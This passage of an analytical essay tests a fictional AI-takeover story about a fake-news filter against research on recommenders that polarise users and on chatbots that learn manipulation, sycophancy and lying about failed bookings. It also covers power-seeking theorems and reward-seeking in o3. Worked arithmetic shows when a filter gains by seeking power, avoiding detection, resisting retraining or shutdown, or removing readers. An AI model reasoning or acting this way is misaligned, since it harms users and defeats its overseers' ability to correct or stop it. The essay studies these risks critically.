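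Part of the reason is that selection among copies can favour results over a longer period than each copy's own training does. But some learners failed even when selection took place after every step. The researchers suspect this was because current and past cooperation are correlated, so an agent that is cooperating now tends to have the higher score that past cooperation brings. They checked this with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action leads to. With γ at zero and no selection among copies, agents in three of five runs still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

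That result is relevant to the story because Hutchins has the filter measure the correlation between its decisions and the spread of fake news. A system that credits a feed with whatever tends to accompany it could come to favour feeds whose benefits come later, although nobody trained it to look ahead.

The same researchers also simulated a news site. Its users come in several types, each with its own interests and loyalty to the site. A small neural network predicts what kind of article a visitor will click on and puts that kind at the top. Users of that type then become more interested in the topic, and they visit more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of population-based training with 20 learners, and compared them with ordinary training from the same random starting points. Population-based training produced accurate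 recommenders sooner. It also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically included only one type of user.

The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than about 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did. This gives some support to the story's emphasis on accuracy, but the 60% figure is specific to this simulation. The researchers also designed the site so that any recommender would change its users to some extent. They found that population-based training could make the change larger while the definition of success stayed the same.

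One proposed remedy, context swapping, keeps moving the learners between separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives something up now leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten learners and selection after every step. It did not work well in the news simulation. Facebook would also have trouble using it, because the method needs separate copies of the environment. Facebook could divide its users into groups, but people in different groups would still share stories with one another.

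### Why show people posts they dislike?

Some recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a whole sequence of actions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines what can happen when clicks are the reward. In the paper, "user tampering" means that a recommender changes people's opinions because the new opinions lead to more reward.

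The paper begins with a causal diagram. Arrows run from each recommendation to the record of the user's clicks, and from that record to the reward. The designers want the system to earn its reward along this path. Its example is two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for the opinions and interests that the system cannot observe. Recommendations can change those opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so the system can also earn reward by changing the user's mind.

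This means a recommender can learn user tampering, but a particular one might not. To decide whether one has, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare its strategy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two strategies ever differ in the same situation, the recommender is exploiting user tampering. This definition doesn't depend on what the system wants or understands. It is very hard to apply outside a simulation, because Facebook has no users with fixed preferences on whom to train a second recommender.

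Researchers had proposed ways to stop AI systems from interfering with their own reward functions. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these don't carry over, because here the reward function works as intended and the user changes. Scoring recommendations against a model of what the user liked at the beginning might still work. But if someone became interested in politics for their own reasons, such a system would keep scoring recommendations by their old preferences.

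Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a recommender on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It showed each user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this effect loosely on studies of polarisation among social media users. They set the discount factor at 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first.

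An invented example with similar numbers shows why a filter could get more clicks by starting with opposing posts. The reader clicks on agreeable posts with probability 0.4 and opposing posts with probability 0.1. Each opposing post multiplies the probability for agreeable posts by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.75. Thirty agreeable posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average.

Suppose the recommender starts with seven opposing posts. These get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the probability for agreeable posts to its maximum of 0.75, since 0.4 × 1.1⁷ is about 0.78. The other 23 posts get 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. Seven is the best number for this reader. Starting with three would get about 14.7 clicks in total, and starting with ten would get 16.

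Showing a single opposing post lowers expected clicks by 0.3 at that step, because the reader clicks on it with probability 0.1 and would have clicked on an agreeable post with probability 0.4. It also raises the probability of a click on every later agreeable post by 0.04. Making up the loss takes eight later posts, so the tactic can increase total clicks only in a sequence of at least nine posts. Training a recommender only on the next click would not reward the tactic. If the sequence never ended, the tactic would increase the discounted total of clicks once the discount factor was above about 0.88.

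The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained learned a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of the session, and their clicks identified them as left-wing. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, despite their low click rate. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. In this simulation, no posts affected the centrist user's opinions, and the recommender showed that user what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

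Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder strategy that shows random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has the best click rate so far. It got about as many clicks. They see this as a further reason to worry, because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also mildly reassuring, since a company in this simulation could give up tampering without losing many clicks. But the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the random posts include some from the opposing side, which polarise people a little by accident.

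A designer might also want the filter to manipulate its readers. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built on an early version of this work. Sparr trained recommenders with rewards designed to make them shift simulated users' political beliefs, one to polarise the population and another to depolarise it. Sparr presented the thesis as a warning about future systems, and did not claim that such manipulation was happening or even feasible at the time.

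### Forecasting the change before release

If a company could forecast what a new recommender would do to its users, it could fix the system before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose making such forecasts from records of past use. They train a model to predict what a user will choose next, structured so that it must first estimate the user's current preferences. They then run the new recommender on users simulated with this model and track how the estimated preferences change.

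Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues compare the user's preferences with two baselines they consider reasonably safe, and treat large departures from them as suspect. The first is the user's preferences at the start. The second is the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. They then train a recommender to choose items that the user would value under both baselines and under their current preferences.

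They tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. These are the average total scores when the recommenders trained directly on those users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by the user's initial preferences | Value by the preferences a random feed would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

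The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving almost everyone's preferences to the same place. Judged by people's initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to ignore it.

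The myopic recommender moved people's preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but by less. Users may therefore change even though myopic training removes the reward for changing them.

A real company would have to rely on the forecasts because it would not know its users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged recommenders with their learned model, it still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But it greatly overestimated the unpenalised system, putting the sum of the three scores at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The researchers had also deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they caution that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

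The method would be awkward to apply to a fake-news filter. A penalty for changing readers would also penalize making them harder to fool, which many people would consider a success. And the random feed, which is supposed to show how people would change naturally, would contain the stories that Facebook wants to remove.

### How much carries over to real platforms

In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which recommendations change people. The experiments show what a learner does when such a rule exists, but they can't show whether real people follow one. For the invented reader, the tactic increases total clicks over 30 posts only if each opposing post raises the click rate for agreeable posts by at least about 2.6%. Over 1,000 posts, a lasting increase of less than 0.1% would be enough. So a system with a long horizon could gain clicks from a very weak influence on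 its users, but only if the influence lasted more than a few posts.

Users may also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models how recommended posts change people's opinions. Users who don't adjust their use of the platform end up somewhere between their original opinion and the one in the posts. Those who gradually cut back return to their original opinion, but eventually stop using the platform. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, considers recommenders that also draw on social networks, and identifies conditions under which users are better off ignoring some recommendations, although they then see less content. These results come from models too, and they assume that users want to limit how far their opinions drift. Readers of Face News would have little reason to be on their guard, because every article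 is accurate.

A change in what people read doesn't prove that their opinions or interests have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which is based on a field experiment, describes how a recommender can underestimate someone's interest in a topic. It rarely shows them the topic, so it gets few clicks that could correct the mistake. If a temporary campaign puts the topic in their feed and they click on it, the recommender learns about an interest they already had and keeps showing them more of the topic after the campaign ends. To an outsider, this would look much like user tampering, because the person starts reading more about a subject after the system has promoted it.

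Many rankers in use are also myopic. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train them to predict only brief engagement with an item. Such a system gets no reward from the later clicks that made the tactic worthwhile with the invented reader. But this defence is weakening. *Impatient Bandits* also discusses a recommender that combines short-term predictions with a forecast of whether someone will form a lasting habit of listening to an item. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described using reinforcement learning for long-term engagement as a growing trend, and cited work by YouTube and Meta.

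Even when each training step rewards only immediate results, the process around it may favor longer-term ones. Companies test new versions of a system over days or weeks, keep the ones that do well, and build on them. This resembles population-based training, except that people do the selecting. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta used such a process to develop 15 successive versions of the language model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time, but each new version also went through a seven-day trial on randomly chosen users, and the team used conversations with released versions to train later ones. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gain in how much active users engaged was 19.4%.

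This isn't evidence that Meta's process selects for changing users' preferences. Engagement can rise because the replies get better, and a week leaves little time for people to change. But selection of this general kind revealed the hidden incentive in the tests by Krueger and colleagues, so training on single replies doesn't by itself show that the whole process is myopic.

### Chatbots trained on approval

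Newer evidence comes from language models, some of which companies have begun to train on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. At first the chatbot almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, because they rated it higher when it supported them. It also learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and to agree strongly with their political opinions, however extreme.

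In another of their settings, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and then gave the chatbot higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This is close to user tampering, since the reward came from changing what people did. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

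These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the manipulation did not require a long horizon. The ratings came from the people the chatbot had just influenced, and setting γ to zero offers no protection when the influence and the reward fall within a single step. The formula for the filter leaves out this possibility because it treats readers' dispositions as fixed for the day, but a feed that made someone anxious in the morning could affect what they shared that evening. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, which did not produce significantly more harmful behaviour. They attribute this to unstable training.

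The chatbot could also learn to manipulate a small minority of users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Hutchins's filter, which keeps a detailed profile of every user, would have much more information about each one.

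The precautions that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but doing so could make the chatbot look safer on public benchmarks. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking experiment, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage customers from booking at all.

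The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied, and there it almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence about motives. Still, a company that searched the reasoning for hostile intentions would usually have found none.

All of these users were simulated, but OpenAI encountered a milder version of the problem with real ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o that April made the model too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept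 the flattery under control. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and started to withdraw it within days.

The GPT-4o case makes it more believable that real approval ratings can push a model towards pleasing people in ways that are bad for them. It also shows why user trials can miss the problem, since people may like being flattered. It is not evidence of the targeted manipulation in the simulations. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

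OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly after the release, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that flattery is a predictable failure because affirming replies tend to score well in short-term evaluations. Training for long-term satisfaction should discourage advice that people later regret, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them, much as the recommender trained by Kasirzadeh and Evans gained clicks by polarising its users. OpenAI's remedy would help only if people's satisfaction were a reliable sign that the model had served them well.

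By late 2026, many language models could exploit people's vulnerabilities when a business gave them a goal to promote. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in conversations with customers. Fourteen of the models pushed the business's goal, and 12 of them targeted distress or financial strain that the customer had disclosed. Two GPT models showed no significant targeting, which suggests that developers can prevent it. Because the models were given their goal, these results don't show that they would learn manipulation from feedback, but they suggest that training on feedback would only have to encourage an ability most of the models already had.

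Detectors trained to distinguish exploitative replies from other attempts to promote the goal were 79% accurate, or 83% if they also saw the customer's message. Language models that judged the replies without this training were at best 62% accurate.

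## Why a system built to reduce fake news might seek power

"A plausible story about AI risk" explains in one sentence why a filter built to steer readers away from hoaxes would seek a friendlier president. The filter concludes that with more power it could keep more fake news from spreading. To reach that conclusion, it has to recognise that its own decisions affect what people share, and that this effect grows with its reach and stops if Facebook switches it off.

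The simulated recommenders that learned to polarise their users needed no such self-model, because they found by trial and error which sequences of posts brought more clicks. A system can learn little about permanent shutdown by trial and error, since it gets no further trials, so the filter would have to reason about an event it had never experienced. Hutchins prepares for this by having a few of the filter's numbers represent the filter itself. A large language model would also have much to draw on in its training text, which includes decades of writing about AI systems and their off switches.

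Some invented numbers show what the filter would gain. Suppose people share 10,000 false stories a day without the filter, and 100 a day when it covers every reader. If it covers a proportion r of readers, and all readers are alike, the daily number of false shares is

F = 10,000 − 9,900r

Each extra percentage point of reach therefore prevents 99 false shares a day. Suppose the filter covers 95% of readers and would cover the rest if a Facebook-friendly politician won an election. Helping that politician means showing slightly worse feeds for 100 days, which adds 20 false shares a day, or 2,000 in all. Full coverage then prevents another 495 a day, so by the fifth day it has prevented more false shares than the campaign added. A myopic filter would not help the politician, because it would consider only the immediate increase in false shares.

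The arithmetic does not cover how the filter would come to consider politicians. Presidential elections happen every four years, so its own records would contain almost no examples of a feed that changed a law. It would have to combine general knowledge of politics with its forecasts about readers, and small errors at each step could outweigh a gain of five percentage points. This would have been difficult for software in 2022, but it is less difficult for a language model in 2026.

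### A means to almost any end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of many kinds would try to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took precautions. For example, he argued that a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012, and philosophers now call it the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. According to the thesis, a few instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

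Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on where it goes. The "power" of a state is, roughly, how well a perfect planner could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the outcomes one action keeps open include a matching copy of everything the other action would keep open. They proved that for most reward functions, the action that keeps more outcomes open is the best one.

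Suppose switching the filter off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes. "Off" has the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or three quarters. If the running filter could choose among 99 outcomes, staying on would be best in 99% of the possible assignments.

The theorem assumes a perfect planner, although Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to planners that are slightly worse than perfect. The theorem also gives every reordering of the rewards equal weight, whereas engineers choose rewards for a purpose. And it does not show that training produces an agent that plans to maximise its reward. Even a perfect planner does not always do best by moving to the state with more options. An appendix to *Optimal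 Policies Tend to Seek Power* compares two states with power of 3/4 and 2/3, and it is more often optimal to enter the less powerful one. This can happen when a state offers many destinations but is not on the shortest path to most of them.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow attacks the thesis more directly in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. Gallow first separates the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is worth pursuing, although the results about Sia's choices don't depend on this distinction. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, given the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly,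 if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, finds that Bostrom's wording fails to separate the same two claims.

Gallow finds that, with random desires, Sia tends to leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and keep more choices open for later. Gallow finds no such tendency towards survival itself, or towards resources, technology or self-improvement, and concludes that the case for expecting catastrophe by default is weak at best.

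This is a good answer to anyone who infers danger from complete ignorance of an AI's goals. It helps less with the filter, because Hutchins tells us its objective. The filter's job has little in common with fetching milk, since it never ends, it covers everyone who reads the news, and people keep producing new hoaxes. Gallow also sets aside the possibility that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. That would be reassuring if the task were small, but the filter can do its task better the more reach it has.

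In the election example, success lowers the daily count from 595 to 100, but if Facebook catches the filter and unplugs it, the count rises to 10,000. Ignoring any downsides of the campaign itself, the attempt lowers the expected count only if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. So the filter has a reason to seek power only if it is very unlikely to be detected, and the closer it already is to full coverage, the more careful it should be.

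Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to Gallow's general point. They add that an AI might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. A state, for example, can seek power without obliterating its rivals because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The filter's objective gives human welfare no weight, though even a modest weight might change what the filter does.

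Facebook could also leave the filter running but retrain it to pursue another goal, such as engagement. By Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning, the filter should resist, since a retrained filter would do less about fake news. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Roughly, an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. One reply, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, is that AI systems will plausibly judge every later state of the world by the values they hold now. Humans roughly do this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that doesn't. The filter's long-run objective works this way too, because it counts false shares the same way every day, whatever software is choosing the feed. A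 filter that pursued this objective would therefore have a reason to resist retraining, even if rationality in general doesn't require it.

### Would the filter remove its readers?

The same invented numbers can test the story's closing argument, in which the filter considers being unplugged and then a world without people. Suppose also that people read a million items a day and that each false share leads to one reading of a false item.

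| | False shares a day | Items read a day | Proportion of reading that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter runs | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Facebook unplugs it | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| There are no readers | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0, undefined |

If the objective is to minimize the number of false shares, an empty world is best, but only slightly better than one in which the filter keeps running. A failed attempt to remove everyone would presumably get the filter unplugged, leaving 10,000 false shares. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected count is 10,000 × (1 − q), which is lower than the 100 with the filter running only if q is above 99%. A filter that expected to keep running would therefore need to be almost certain of success before it tried. Hutchins's filter still depends on human factory workers, so its success would be far from certain.

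The threat of unplugging makes the gamble more attractive. Let p be the chance that Facebook unplugs the filter if the filter does nothing. The filter's expected count is then 100 + 9,900p, and the attempt is worth making if q is above 0.99 × (1 − p). At p = 50%, a chance of success just under 50% is enough. A filter that expected to be shut down soon would therefore accept much worse odds of reaching an empty world. With these numbers, a company that announced a shutdown date because its filter frightened it would give the filter a motive to make the attempt.

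If the objective were instead the proportion of what people read that is false, removing half the readers at random would leave 50 false items out of 500,000, which is still 0.01%, so the filter would gain nothing. With no readers, the proportion is undefined. A programmer would need to notice this, because a common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a tiny number to the denominator. That would give a world with no readers a proportion of exactly zero and bring back the original problem.

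Even a carefully coded proportion creates odd incentives. Suppose a small group of gullible people accounts for 10,000 of the million items read and 90 of the 100 false ones. Without them, the proportion of false items would fall from 0.01% to about 0.001%. If the measure covers only Facebook, the filter could achieve this by driving them off the platform. It could also halve the proportion by persuading everyone to read twice as much, if all the extra items were accurate.

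Under the new measure, the filter still has a reason to avoid being unplugged. Unplugging it raises the proportion from 0.01% to 1% and the count from 100 to 10,000, so both become a hundred times worse. The filter also still benefits from covering more readers. Hutchins's last line is therefore the easiest part of the argument to fix, but fixing it leaves most of the takeover scenario unchanged.

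Facebook could try scoring the filter only on the days when it runs. If the score is the total number of false shares on those days, every extra day makes the score worse, so the filter has a reason to get itself switched off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) pursues a more careful version of the idea, in which agents have preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. Such a filter would prefer 30 days with 3,000 false shares to 30 days with 4,000, but would have no preference between running for 30 days and running for 300. The training method reduces an agent's reward when it keeps choosing the same length, so that it learns to choose the length at random and to do its job well whichever length comes up.

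This would remove the filter's reason to resist being shut down if the training worked on such a capable system, but the agents that Thornley and colleagues trained were far simpler. The filter would still have a reason to seek wider reach, because over the same 30 days, a filter that covers everyone prevents more false shares than one that covers half the public.

### Is the filter only a tool?

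A content filter may seem no more likely than a calculator to resist being switched off. Gallow raises a version of this objection before setting it aside. An AI might play chess, write emails, manage someone's money and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things, just as most technology works without anything we would seriously call a desire.

How the filter selects its outputs matters more here than whether it has desires. A simple filter might read a post and estimate the probability that the post is false. Its estimate for a post about vaccines wouldn't depend on who will win the next election, or on whether a new law might put the filter out of use. Facebook could add a fixed rule, such as moving any post with an estimate above 90% to the bottom of the feed. This system would make mistakes and might be biased, but its objective wouldn't lead it to seek political power,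 because it wouldn't compare possible futures.

Hutchins's filter forecasts how much fake news will spread under each arrangement of the feed and picks the arrangement with the least. Once its forecasts extend far enough to include elections and whether the filter is switched off, these will also affect which posts people see, whether or not we say the filter has a goal.

The tool objection is excellent advice for Facebook. A classifier with a fixed rule would probably catch a good deal of fake news, and a company that stopped there would not have to worry about the story's second premise. But the objection is weaker as a prediction of what a company would build. Hutchins gives the filter extra freedom because separating fact from fiction requires following events and tracing how stories spread, and a company would be tempted for the same reason to build a system that judged its own effects.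 AI companies in 2026 sell systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which suggests that customers often want more than a tool.

### Understanding an instruction and following it

Anyone who has used a modern chatbot may find the story's ending silly, because a chatbot asked to reduce fake news would understand that it isn't meant to kill the readers.

The complaint is a fair objection to stories in which a machine ruins the world by taking someone's words too literally. But the filter's objective is a number, and understanding why Facebook chose that number would not change what training rewards. A tax adviser can know what parliament meant by a rule and still recommend the loophole. Knowing the intention even helps the adviser predict which loopholes the authorities are likely to notice.

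Experiments on language models have begun to separate the two abilities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data reveals that an automatic grader rewards even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, registers what the user wants but explicitly disregards it so that it can satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

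A company could still use a model's understanding of what people want by building it into the training. Instead of counting shares of false articles, Facebook could have a language model judge whether its managers would approve of each action if they knew all the facts. Any plan to remove the readers would get a very low score, but a long run of accurate articles that happened to favour one candidate might get a high one, because the judge would see the same unobjectionable articles as everybody else.

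### What training instils

Training can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The AI learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Nobody could have seen the difference during training, because both led to the same place.

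A language model could similarly learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards, instead of what its developers want. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour, so they looked for a way to distinguish it from a model that aims for what its developers want. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents about what its grader and its developers preferred. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership valued finishing the task. They then gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour. They used training rather than the simpler method of putting the claims into the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised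 a test.

One task forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish some coding. The researchers compared versions from different stages of a training run for o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. These are the rates at which the models broke their promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
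|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The model broke its promise more often when told that its grader rewarded task completion than when told that it rewarded honesty. The gap was 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 points late in it. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty made the model honest. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on what it expected to be rewarded.

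Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on matters of no moral importance. Across 14 coding evaluations, they instilled beliefs in models about who preferred, for example, double quotation marks. On average, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did, while their responses to disagreements between other parties changed comparatively little. In another experiment, ordinary copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted their behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and copies trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

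The o3 results come from unfinished models, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Some models also recognised that they were being tested for reward-seeking. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so a low score on such a test is hard to interpret.

*Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, suggests why training might favour this habit. It starts from the idea that reinforcement learning makes any pattern of reasoning more common if it tends to accompany high reward, and hypothesises that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a model trains for 10,000 rounds on a single kind of task, a trick that works only on that task and a general habit of guessing what the grader wants both get 10,000 rounds of practice. If the same rounds cover 100 kinds of task, each special trick gets 100 rounds, but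 the general habit still gets 10,000. In the post's toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start, and each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. As a stopgap, a commenter on the post suggested rewarding models for staying on task as well as for the result.

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues made this kind of argument more formal in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* proposes, the filter would be a likely candidate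 for it, since its model serves all of Facebook's products and learns from both news and program code.

A reward-seeking filter would behave differently from the one in the story. It would pursue a low reading on Facebook's measure of fake news, and would reduce fake news only as far as that lowered the reading. If the measure relied on human fact-checkers, the filter could get a low reading by keeping false stories out of their feeds and leaving everyone else's alone. It would have little reason to seek a world without readers unless someone was still going to score it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) makes this kind of cheating more plausible. The study trained language models in four games with a hidden loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to.

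That might at first be less dangerous than a filter that aims to abolish fake news, but Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that this may not last. An AI that pursues reward, or continued use by the company, may do work that only appears good. One copy might also form an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal on to other copies through shared memory or further training. The goal would need to arise only once. None of the experiments on o3 tested this possible mechanism.

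Reinforcement learning might also instil better habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from areas such as health and education, to see whether the good behaviour would carry over to different situations. If it does, reinforcement learning need not produce schemers. But a model whose only goal was to please its graders could also behave well in many new situations if it believed that graders like honesty, so it would be useful to run the test with the invented documents on these models.

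Together, the experiments make it quite believable that training could give the filter an aim Facebook did not intend. They provide much less support for the idea that it would have the particular aim in the story, or that it would follow a plan that relies on elections and takes years to work.

### A shorter route to self-improvement

In the story, the filter improves itself indirectly, by steering Facebook's engineers towards useful papers. In 2022 an AI system had hardly any other way to improve itself, because it could not do much research on its own.

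By September 2026, OpenAI had what it called an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour.

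A follow-up that November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often the agents succeeded. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models.

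Anthropic's models also seem to be speeding up the development of their successors. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimated that performance on clearly defined tasks was improving at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

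OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. That may be changing too. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

A filter built in 2026 would therefore have less need to show papers to engineers. If Facebook used the same model for its research, the model could write the code for its own next version. This would be much faster than the route in the story. It would also be easier to inspect, because reviewers can read a code change and may well ask why it is there, whereas a relevant paper in an engineer's feed gives them nothing to review.

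## How far a selection of true stories can move opinion

In "A plausible story about AI risk", Murpt wins the presidency without Face News printing any false articles. Whether this could happen depends on how much the choice of true stories alone can move opinion, and how much opinion has to move to change an election result.

### Misleading people without lying

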